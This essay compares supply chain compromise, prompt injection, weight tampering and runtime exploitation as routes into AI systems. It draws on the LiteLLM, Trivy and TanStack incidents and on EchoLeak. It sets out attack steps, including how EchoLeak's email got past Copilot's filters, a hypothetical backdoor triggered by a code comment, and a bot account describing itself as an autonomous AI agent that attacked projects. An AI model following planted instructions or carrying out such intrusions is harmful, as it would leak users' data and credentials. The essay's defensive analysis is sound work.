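# Are supply chain attacks the main way into AI systems? A comparison with prompt injection, weight tampering and runtime exploitation

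## Four ways into an AI system, and what "main" can mean

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to misuse, corrupt or disable them. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools, credentials and permissions it runs with, and the model is often a small part of it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a deployed model as one software component among sensors, data stores and other parts. It identifies openings for an attacker in the learned model, the data, the software infrastructure, the run-time environment and the hardware.

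Most of the argument about defending AI systems concerns four routes in: corrupted components, hostile text, altered models, and ordinary weaknesses in the running software. Security people disagree about which is the main one, partly over facts and partly because they mean different things by "attack" and "main". The disagreement over meaning is easier to clear up.

### A coding agent and the four routes

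A small software company might publish a free library for other programmers and use a coding agent to fix its bugs. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the basic loop, in which a program prompts a model, processes the output (for example, by calling a function the model has selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. This loop lets a model that only produces text run commands on a computer.

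A typical job starts when someone outside the company files a bug report on the project's public page. The agent's control program puts the report into the model's input, below the company's standing instructions. The model, which the company downloaded from a public repository and runs on its own server, replies with a plan and a command, and the control program runs the command. Often the command installs a package (a bundle of code published by other programmers) that the fix or its tests need. When the tests pass, the agent uploads a new version of the library to a public registry. It holds a credential for this, a secret key that proves to the registry that the upload comes from the company. Other people's programs then install the new version, mostly without anyone looking at it.

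An attack route is the path by which an attacker first gains influence over the system. This agent has all four.

In a supply chain compromise, an attacker corrupts a component that the victim gets from someone else and trusts, before or as the victim installs it. Suppose an attacker takes over the account of the volunteer who maintains a small date-formatting package and adds code that copies any credentials it finds. The agent installs the package normally and the code runs with the agent's permissions, without the model making any mistake. NIST points out that AI is software, so it inherits the usual reliance on third-party code, and that AI development adds dependencies on collected data, models that other organisations trained, and plugins.

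An attacker can use the bug report for prompt injection, which is text or other input that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to instruct it. A stranger could report a plausible bug and also direct the agent to paste the contents of a private configuration file into its reply. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the hostile text sits in material that the model reads for a task. The attacker then only needs to be able to change something the model will read, which anyone with an account on the public page can do here.

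Weight tampering alters a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. An attacker can change the numbers directly or corrupt the data and training that produce them. For example, an attacker might train the company's model a little further so that it leaves out a security check when a particular comment appears in a file, but otherwise writes sound code. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. An intruder who can write to the server could replace the original model with the altered one. An attacker could also upload the altered model to the public repository and wait for the company to download it, which would make the attack a supply chain compromise too.

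Runtime exploitation means attacking the running system through software flaws, misconfiguration, exposed services or stolen credentials. For example, the agent's control program might have a web page for starting jobs, which an engineer left open to the internet without a password. A stranger who finds the page can start a job without fooling the model or corrupting anything it depends on. Smith and Ingram, citing earlier research, argue that if an attacker already has access to a system, cyber attacks on its AI part are often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature.

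### What a route is not

Each of these attacks can end with a stranger holding the publishing credential and uploading a malicious version of the library under the company's name, so the harm alone does not show how the attacker got in. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) separate the two in a similar way in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, a catalogue for Cisco, which sells security products. They list 19 objectives (what an attacker wants) and 40 techniques (how the attacker gets it), and they warn that one technique often serves several objectives. NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system, making it misperform, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on its use, and it places some attacks under more than one goal for the same reason.

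A route also differs from a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets the attacker through or makes the result worse. In the bug-report attack, the route is prompt injection. One vulnerability is that the model cannot separate instructions from data. Another is that the agent can publish a release without a person's approval. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, calls this excessive agency, meaning more permissions, tools or autonomy than the task needs. If the company removed the publishing permission, the stranger's text would still reach the model, but the attacker could do much less with it.

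*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses Meta's rule of thumb for agents with approval. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The coding agent has all three, so under Meta's rule it should not work without supervision.

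Published risk lists do not always keep these distinctions. OWASP's (2025) list for agents includes supply chain vulnerabilities alongside goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, but an attacker who gets in through a corrupted package may go on to do any of the other three. A high rank on such a list is therefore weak evidence about how attackers get in.

Two neighbouring attacks are easy to confuse with the four routes. The first is weight theft, in which a thief copies the model's weights or reconstructs some information about them by sending the model carefully chosen queries. Theft alone doesn't change the model's behaviour, so it gives the thief no influence over the coding agent. NIST classifies it as a privacy attack, whereas it classifies model poisoning as an attack that needs control of the model's parameters. Theft can still help an attacker later, because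 a full copy of a model can be searched for inputs that make it misbehave. Some inputs that researchers found this way on open models also worked on closed ones.

The other is jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, for instance to write malware that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, objected to people calling this "prompt injection". He had coined that term for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted text to untrusted text from somebody else. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition of jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model.

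Not everyone follows his usage. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. Blue41's *prompt injection 101*, an explainer on the website of the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal, and prompt injection and poisoned training data as methods of reaching it.

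For the coding agent the useful difference is who gains what. An employee who jailbreaks it could already give it instructions, and now gets output that the model's developer wanted to prevent. The stranger with the bug report had no say over the agent at all and acquires some. Only the stranger has found a way in. (The boundary blurs in a public chatbot, where a customer may give some instructions but has no authority to override the operator's.)

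Attackers also use AI as a tool. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI to assist in cyber operations. If a criminal has a chatbot draft an email that tricks an accountant into giving up a password, the attack uses AI but doesn't target an AI system, so it should be counted separately. If the same criminal uses a chatbot to find the coding agent's unprotected web page, the agent is a target and the route is runtime exploitation, just as it would be if the criminal had found the page by hand.

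### Three meanings of "main"

The "main" route into an AI system could be the most common starting point for successful attacks, the route whose attacks cause the greatest total loss, or the one where a little more defensive effort would prevent the most harm.

These can easily differ. For example, a hypothetical larger company might run many coding agents like the one above and know its risks exactly. All the figures here are invented.

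| Route | Successful attacks a year | Average loss per attack | Loss a year | Yearly loss that the next $50,000 of defence prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | 4 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Prompt injection | 40 | $5,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Weight tampering | 0.1 (one in ten years) | $2,500,000 | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Runtime exploitation | 10 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |

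The yearly loss is the number of attacks multiplied by the average loss per attack. The last column is the yearly loss multiplied by the share of it that the new spending would remove. That share is 60% for runtime exploitation, because this company has left several services open and can close them cheaply. It is 10% for everything else.

Which route is the main one depends on the measure used. Prompt injection is the most frequent, with 40 of roughly 54 attacks, while supply chain compromise causes the largest losses, at just over half of the total. A security manager with $50,000 left in the budget should spend it on runtime weaknesses. Spending it on prompt injection would be a poor investment here, because it would save $20,000 a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself.

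"Most damaging" can mean the largest loss from a single attack or the largest average loss per year. Weight tampering ranks first by a wide margin on single-attack losses, which might reasonably matter more to an organisation that could not survive a loss of $2.5 million. The figures also depend on whose losses count. The table excludes harm to people who install a malicious version of the company's library, and including it could considerably change the figures for any route that reaches the publishing credential.

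The best place to spend next also changes as the company spends. After the first $50,000 goes to closing open services, the yearly loss from runtime exploitation drops to $120,000. Even if a second $50,000 spent there also removed 60% of the remaining loss, it would save $72,000, less than the $80,000 saved by spending it on the supply chain.

This last meaning matters most to someone deciding which defences to fund. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing how often attacks succeed, what they cost and how well a particular defence works. NIST deliberately does not address how organisations should make such decisions, so its taxonomy can help a defender name an attack but not decide where to spend money.

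People who argue about priorities often switch between these meanings, and each of the four main positions relies on a different mix of them. Those who put supply chain compromise first argue that AI systems run strangers' code and models with the systems' own permissions, and that one corrupted component can reach everybody who installs it. Those who put prompt injection first argue that anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to steer it, and that nobody has a dependable way to stop this inside the model. Those who prioritise weight tampering point out that a backdoor can survive later training, and that people cannot inspect weights for hidden behaviour the way they can inspect source code. Those who prioritise runtime exploitation argue that attackers mostly do not need such sophisticated methods when services are exposed and credentials are unprotected, and that an agent's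 permissions determine how much damage an attack by any other route can do.

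## The case for putting supply chain compromise first

People who put supply chain compromise first start from the attacker's effort. An attacker who corrupts a popular package can get into every company that installs it, possibly for no more work than getting into one company through an unprotected web page.

They also argue that a corrupted component can bypass the model's safeguards and help the attacker corrupt others. The coding agent from the last section installs the corrupted date-formatting package because the project's list of dependencies names it. Neither training the model to refuse harmful requests nor filtering everything it reads and writes stops the malicious code, because the code never passes through the model. If the code copies a credential that allows publishing, the attacker can corrupt another package and repeat the attack.

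Much of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Snyk (2026) sells tools for checking software dependencies. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* (2026) recommends the company's own scanner alongside its analysis of an attack. Trend Micro, which describes the reach of one attack as "staggering", also sells security products. Rivals can easily check what these companies report about a particular piece of malware, but the companies' view of how much the problem matters deserves more suspicion.

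Two organisations with little to sell also take the threat seriously. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, considers the rise in supply chain compromises a significant threat. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, describes a cycle in which attackers steal developers' credentials, use them to corrupt more packages, and continue for as long as this yields more credentials. PyPI may have some financial interest, since the report ends with a request for sponsors. Both sources discuss organisations and programmers in general, and neither compares supply chain compromise with the other ways into an AI system.

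### How a package attack works

A typical attack on a popular package, whether on PyPI or on npm (the main registry for JavaScript), goes like this:

1. The attacker obtains a credential that allows publishing. It often comes from the project's build pipeline, the automated system that tests the code, packages it and uploads new releases.
2. The attacker uploads a corrupted release with a new version number. The package is the real one, with its real name and reputation. PyPI contrasts this with most of the malware it sees, which people publish as new packages, often under names that resemble popular ones.
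3. Other people's computers fetch the release automatically. A project can "pin" a dependency, which means naming the exact version it wants. If it names no version, or only a minimum, the installer normally takes the newest.
4. The malicious code runs, either during installation or when a program that uses the package starts.
5. The code collects passwords, keys and tokens and sends them to a server that the attacker controls. If these include publishing credentials, the attacker can return to step 1 with a different package.

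Once attackers upload a corrupted release, victims can install it without making a new mistake. An earlier decision about how to list dependencies usually exposes them, and most projects make the same choice. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* checked 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on one library when attackers corrupted it, and found that 88% accepted version ranges that included the corrupted releases. The count leaves out packages that depended on the library through another package.

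### From Trivy to LiteLLM

That library was LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI services. It lets programmers switch between models from different companies without rewriting much code. Many companies run it as a proxy, a central server that all their requests to models pass through. According to PyPI, it is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attack on it began in Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for weaknesses in software. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

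They used it on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and to change what the older versions contained. Projects that run Trivy on the code-hosting site GitHub commonly refer to it by a version label, which anyone with enough access to the repository can point to different code. The attackers moved 76 of 77 labels on the component that most of these projects use. A project that had not changed its settings in years could therefore run the malicious code the next time its pipeline started. The altered script stole credentials and then performed the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

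Existing automation then helped spread the malicious release. According to Boost Security, a bot at Homebrew, a popular software installer for Macs and Linux, detected the new Trivy release and submitted it for inclusion. The release passed automated tests on six platforms, and Homebrew accepted it without human review. Aqua's team removed the malicious files about three hours after the attack began, but the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions on 22 March.

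LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, a security scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's CEO and CTO, identify three weaknesses in this setup. The pipeline did not pin Trivy's version, all its stages shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials that any program running there could read. They believe the corrupted Trivy took those credentials during a scan.

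LiteLLM's maintainers blame Trivy. They describe this as a belief rather than a finding, but theirs is the better account because they know what their pipeline ran. FutureSearch, citing an analysis by Snyk, blamed a different scanner, made by Checkmarx. The malware in one of the LiteLLM releases did send stolen data to a web address imitating Checkmarx's name.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attacker uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained code to collect cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and other secrets. In 1.82.7 the code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, but in 1.82.8 the attacker added a file that Python executes whenever it starts. The standard Python installer is itself a Python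 program, so installing the package was enough to run the code.

That change also gave the attack away. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the malware again and started another, until the computer ran out of resources. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack. Trend Micro argues that without this bug nobody would have noticed and the attackers would still be collecting secrets. That may be too strong, since somebody might have spotted the uploads another way, but the quick discovery owed a lot to luck. The attackers also tried to slow the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots spammed the public discussion of the problem and that someone using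 the project owner's account closed it.

The accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch 46 minutes, and PyPI 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI is almost certainly right, because it runs the registry and received its first report of the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the shorter windows would already have closed. A timeline from the security company Integrity360 (2026) also puts FutureSearch's discovery of the malware at 11:48 UTC, 23 minutes after the time FutureSearch's own analysis gives for PyPI blocking it.

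The mistake also affects the best-known statistic about the attack, FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads, which covers only the 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over the whole period.

### Who did it

Some reports blame the attack on Trivy on an AI bot named hackerbot-claw, and others blame a criminal group named TeamPCP, mostly because they confuse two stages of the attack.

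InfoQ (2026) reported that a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked seven public projects in February and ran its own code in five of them, including Trivy. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model. Snyk holds that hackerbot-claw stole the Trivy token on 28 February. Boost Security thinks another account, MegaGame10418, probably took it the day before and that hackerbot-claw then checked that it worked. Its evidence for the check is that Trivy's service account created branches with robot and lobster emojis in their names, which hackerbot-claw had used in its own submissions. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* (2026) traces the account of that name to an attempt at the same technique a month earlier.

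Aqua links the March attack to TeamPCP because it found the group's name inside the malware and saw similarities to the group's earlier tools. It warns that the name could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible. CERT-EU also names TeamPCP, but it relies on Aqua for this, so it should not count as an independent identification.

TeamPCP probably carried out the March attacks using access that somebody gained in February. Aqua does not name who took the token, and Boost Security published its reconstruction before it had finished checking it. It is also unclear how autonomous hackerbot-claw was, because a self-description on a GitHub account is weak evidence. LiteLLM is therefore not a proven case of an AI agent attacking the AI supply chain.

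### What the attackers got

Not every download represents a separate compromise. Automated pipelines often reinstall the same packages on every run, so one company may account for hundreds of downloads. Some of the computers that downloaded the package hold no useful secrets. Many people who downloaded version 1.82.7 never loaded the proxy component, so the malware never ran for them.

FutureSearch's figures allow a rough correction. Of the 46,996 downloads it counted, 23,142 were installations of version 1.82.8 with the standard Python installer, which triggered the malware immediately. That is about half. FutureSearch treats these as 23,142 separate environments, which is reasonable if each temporary machine in a pipeline counts as one, but it doesn't give a number of victims. (The other half were not all safe either, because 1.82.8 would also run the next time Python started.)

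The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor confirmed a security incident connected to LiteLLM. It described itself as one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*), but it had an obvious interest in looking like one victim among many, so its statement is poor evidence of how many firms were affected.

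The Next Web (2026) reports that the breach exposed about four terabytes of data, including source code, recorded interviews, identity documents and possibly the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. These figures come from court filings and the hackers' claims. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their AI projects.

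A different group, Lapsus$, claimed the Mercor theft and published samples, and SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got the data. It may have bought or received credentials that TeamPCP stole through LiteLLM. That would fit the pattern of one group stealing keys and another using them, but the public evidence doesn't establish that this happened.

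The European Commission's case is better documented, though it came through Trivy and did not involve an AI system. The Commission received the corrupted version of Trivy through its normal update channels. CERT-EU concluded with high confidence that the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March, the day of the Trivy attack. The first alerts came on 24 March. By then the attackers had created another access key, and they took about 340 gigabytes of data (91.7 gigabytes compressed) relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. The extortion group ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March. CERT-EU found no sign that anyone had altered the websites or moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts.

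*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites an estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, that the whole campaign affected more than 1,000 cloud software environments. This is probably the most useful indication of scale, and it is around a hundredth of the LiteLLM download count, even though it covers more attacks.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

The LiteLLM attackers had to find and corrupt each package themselves, but a worm spreads on its own. It steals publishing credentials from an infected machine, uses them to add itself to more packages, and does the same on machines that install those packages. Snyk dates the first worm of this kind on npm to September 2025, when Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages. A second wave in November infected 492 packages with a combined 132 million monthly downloads.

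A campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April 2026. The security company Socket suspects TeamPCP again, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026). On 11 May the campaign reached TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to the project's post-mortem, as reported in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Snyk counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages across the whole wave.

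TanStack had done better than LiteLLM in one respect, because the attackers found no long-lived publishing credential to steal. They got their own code into the project's build pipeline by exploiting an unsafe setting for handling outside contributions and planting files in a cache that the pipeline reuses. When the release process ran, their code read a short-lived publishing token from the computer's memory. traeai's *Postmortem* (2026), a machine-written summary of TanStack's account, agrees that the attackers stole no npm tokens and instead extracted a temporary one while the process ran.

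The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance attestations, the signed statements that npm packages can carry to show where and how they were built. Attestations should let users notice a release that did not come from the project's normal process, but these packages did come from it, and their attestations correctly named TanStack's own release workflow as the source (Borecraft, 2026). Snyk calls this the first npm worm to produce packages with valid attestations.

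The limits of publishing safeguards support the case for putting supply chain compromise first. After the LiteLLM attack, FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials, would have prevented it. That is probably true if the attackers got in the way they seem to have, because the corrupted scanner would have had no permanent PyPI credential to read. But the TanStack attackers got past a comparable arrangement seven weeks later. A defender who checks where a package comes from still has to trust the project's whole build pipeline, which very few users can inspect.

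The effects on AI companies are harder to judge. Borecraft, a weaker source than the others here, lists packages from the French AI developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI among those the campaign hit. A corrupted package endangers the people who install it, but it does not show that the attackers reached the company's models or its customers' data.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, has published a fuller account confirming that the TanStack attack reached it on 11 May. Mandiant, which it hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. The credential theft therefore does not appear to have led to more corrupted software, at least there.

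One feature of the worm does concern AI agents directly. Borecraft reports that the worm changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the malware ran again whenever the programmer opened the project, even if they had removed the infected package. Snyk traces the technique to the April wave and describes it as the first use of a coding agent for this purpose. The malware did the same to VS Code, an ordinary code editor, so the attackers seem to have treated the agent as one more program that developers open every day.

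### Components made for agents

Agents also use components that ordinary software does not. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A skill is a downloadable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. Anyone can publish either, and people often install them with less scrutiny than they give traditional packages.

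The security company Koi Security reported an early and very clear case in September 2025. An npm package named postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service with no connection to the package. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the sixteenth added a line of code that sent the attacker a hidden copy of every message. The attack didn't rely on any mistake by the model, which could not have detected the problem from the tool's description or replies because the tool still sent each email as requested.

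Skills have had a worse record. In February 2026 Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public directory for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them malicious, about one in eight. Most of these came from a single campaign. Typically, the skill came with instructions for installing software it supposedly needed, which was actually malware that steals passwords. The one-in-eight figure counts each listed skill once, however many people installed it. If most of the malicious skills had few users, the proportion of installations that did harm could be much lower.

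Install counts have the opposite weakness. A malicious campaign on skills.sh, another directory, reportedly reached 1.7 million installs, but one person can install a skill on several machines, an automated script can install it thousands of times, and some copies never run. Without knowing how many copies ran and what they took, we can't compare this campaign with LiteLLM, let alone with a different kind of attack.

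These components fit the argument better than most packages do, since the victims are AI systems by definition. But supply chain compromise is also hardest to separate from prompt injection here, because a malicious skill can consist entirely of text that the model reads as instructions.

### Attacks on developers or attacks on AI

A sceptic could object that most of the facts above have little to do with AI. Trivy is a general security scanner and TanStack is for building websites. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign that hit LiteLLM had already gone through Trivy, npm, Aqua's internal code and Checkmarx, and three days later it reached telnyx, a package for telephone services. The Trivy malware searched for cryptocurrency wallets and VPN settings as well as cloud keys. Trend Micro itself describes AI tools as "high-value collateral" of attacks on the components beneath them,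 which implies that they were often not the target.

The usual reply is that AI tooling gathers many credentials in one place. Trend Micro notes that LiteLLM sits between developers and nearly every major model provider. A company that runs it as a proxy may keep the keys for several providers on one server, perhaps with a database password as well. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 offers some support for this, since it ran only where someone used the proxy component, where such keys collect. LiteLLM's notice adds that agent frameworks and MCP servers may have installed the library without their users' knowledge.

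This reply is right about the exposure but is overstated if it treats AI as a special case. The European Commission lost a powerful cloud key through a vulnerability scanner rather than an AI tool. Build pipelines of every kind collect credentials, and AI proxies are a fairly recent addition to the many places where thieves can find them. The available evidence shows that AI tools can be valuable to thieves, but not that they hold more valuable credentials than the average build pipeline.

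For someone defending an AI system, though, the attacker's intentions matter less than the objection suggests. The coding agent's owners lose the same publishing credential whether the thief was looking for AI companies or for cryptocurrency. The objection weakens these incidents as evidence that criminals are targeting AI, but does much less to weaken them as evidence that supply chain attacks harm AI systems.

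A more serious problem with the one-to-many argument is that it describes how far an attack could spread, which ordinary precautions can greatly reduce. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version, so at least half of the installs in those two and a half hours did not pick up the malware. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs) also avoided the malware, because the company had pinned the versions inside it. PyPI also suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release, which would have been long enough to avoid this attack.

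A few spectacular cases also don't show how common supply chain compromise is. Investigators write long reports about attacks like the LiteLLM compromise because they are unusual and affect many people at once, but rarely about a single stolen password at a small company. Measuring frequency requires broader evidence, such as IBM's surveys of organisations that have had breaches.

Attackers' choices are perhaps better evidence for the supply chain view than any download count. *The Rise of TeamPCP and the Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Krishnasamy, Malik and Lopez de Toledo Soler, 2026) tracks TeamPCP from December 2025 to May 2026, as the group moved from attacking exposed cloud servers to corrupting software components. It already knew how to break into badly configured systems one at a time, and presumably could have continued. This is only one group, and it may have had reasons that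 outsiders can't see, but the change is what one would expect if corrupting a shared component gained attackers more.

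## The case for putting prompt injection first

People who put prompt injection first point to how little the attacker needs. A stranger may need only the victim's email address to attack an email assistant this way, whereas TeamPCP needed a stolen publishing credential before it could attack anyone through LiteLLM. Supporters of this view also argue that the weakness comes from the way language models work, so no software update is likely to remove it.

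### One stream of tokens

Before each reply, a language model's control program combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the text of any web pages, emails or files that seem relevant. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2026 report on agents traces prompt injection to this single sequence, because nobody has a reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data.

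Developers can put special tokens around the system prompt, the user's message and the retrieved text, and train the model to treat each differently. But the model only learns a tendency to do so. The words of a hostile email still go into the same calculation as the user's words, because a model that ignored the email couldn't summarise it.

NIST compared prompt injection to SQL injection, which programmers know how to fix. Programs use SQL to query databases, and the attack works when a program pastes a visitor's text directly into a command. A parameterised query instead has a placeholder for the visitor's text, which the program sends separately. The database parses the command before filling the placeholder, so it can only use the text as a value to store or look up.

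In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals against relying on the comparison with SQL injection. He argues that a programmer can make a database keep instructions separate from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. One of his examples is a recruiter's tool that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter has no equivalent of a parameterised query for passing the CV to the model safely. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection.

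David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused deputy attack, somebody with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but for language models he advises assuming that the confusion will happen and planning as if the attacker had direct access to whatever tools the model can use.

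The comparison also fails because honest people put instructions in emails and documents all the time, whereas an honest visitor to a website never needs to type a database command into a form. A bug report normally lists steps for reproducing the bug, and the coding agent from the first section should follow them. Users want a model to act on some outsiders' instructions and ignore others, and the right choice often depends on what the user would have wanted. Even a model that could perfectly tell the bug report from the system prompt would still have to decide which instructions to follow.

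### From a planted email to leaked data

Suppose an employee's AI assistant can search her mailbox and her company's files. An attacker sends her an email about parental leave. The email also contains an instruction that any answer about parental leave should include an image whose web address contains private details from the assistant's other material. She never opens the email. A month later, she asks the assistant how much leave she can take. Its search software finds both the company's policy and the attacker's email, because both are about leave, and adds them to the model's input with her question. The model answers her and also follows the attacker's instruction. When her computer displays the answer, it tries to load the image and so sends the address, including the private details, to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads them in the log.

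Aim Security built an attack like this, called EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the email could mention a subject such as staff onboarding or leave, so that Copilot would find it when the victim asked about that subject. Security people call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, though she does have to ask Copilot something related.

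Microsoft had built defences against prompt injection into Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past each one. A filter checked incoming text for injection attempts, so they worded the email as a request to its human reader. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers but missed links written in a less common format. The page that displayed the answers could load images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

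There is no known victim. Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attackers reached sensitive user data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the flaw's public record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces. CISA made that entry three days after the announcement and may have relied on Microsoft. Users could also easily overlook an attack whose only visible sign is a broken image. Still, Microsoft runs Copilot and was better placed than anyone to search for signs of the attack, so its denial is probably right.

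Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use, although the only known attackers were the researchers who reported the flaw. Willison (2025) considered it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He blames the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta's rule for agents also guards against this combination.

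### What the attacker needs

To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an email. They didn't need an account at the victim's company or access to Microsoft's code or the model's weights. If an agent browses the web, putting text on a page might be enough.

It took specialists to find the combination of flaws that made EchoLeak work, and Reddy and Gujral expect that Microsoft's filter would have caught a blunt command to ignore previous instructions. Once the specialists had found it, though, much the same email could have worked against many companies, and CISA's record lists the attack as one that can be automated. Prompt injection can therefore share what makes supply chain attacks alarming, which is that one attack can reach many victims, at least where many companies use the same assistant. A single repair can also protect them all. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for everybody at once,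 whereas each company that ran the malicious LiteLLM had to replace its own stolen credentials.

Each new source of text an assistant reads gives more people a chance to attempt prompt injection. Connecting it to a calendar gives that chance to anyone who can send an invitation, and connecting it to a shared folder gives it to anyone who can add a file. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, links the threat to this wide range of content and to the growing use of agents. Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, says that prompt injection isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from. The admission is fairly credible because Google sells an assistant that reads people's email and has good reason to sound reassuring.

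Advocates also point out that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. These links show that an injection can cause many kinds of trouble, because agents have many kinds of tools, but they don't show how often injections happen. Help Net Security goes further, claiming in a headline that prompt injection drives most security failures of agents in production. But several of the article's leading examples, including LiteLLM and postmark-mcp, are corrupted packages. The article also states as fact that hackerbot-claw carried out the LiteLLM attack, which is unproven.

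The argument's stronger claim is that defenders can't reliably stop a model from following hostile text. Researchers have tested this directly and at length.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten mainly against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team objected that the inventors had mostly tested against fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones, whereas a serious attacker would study the defence and adapt the attack to it.

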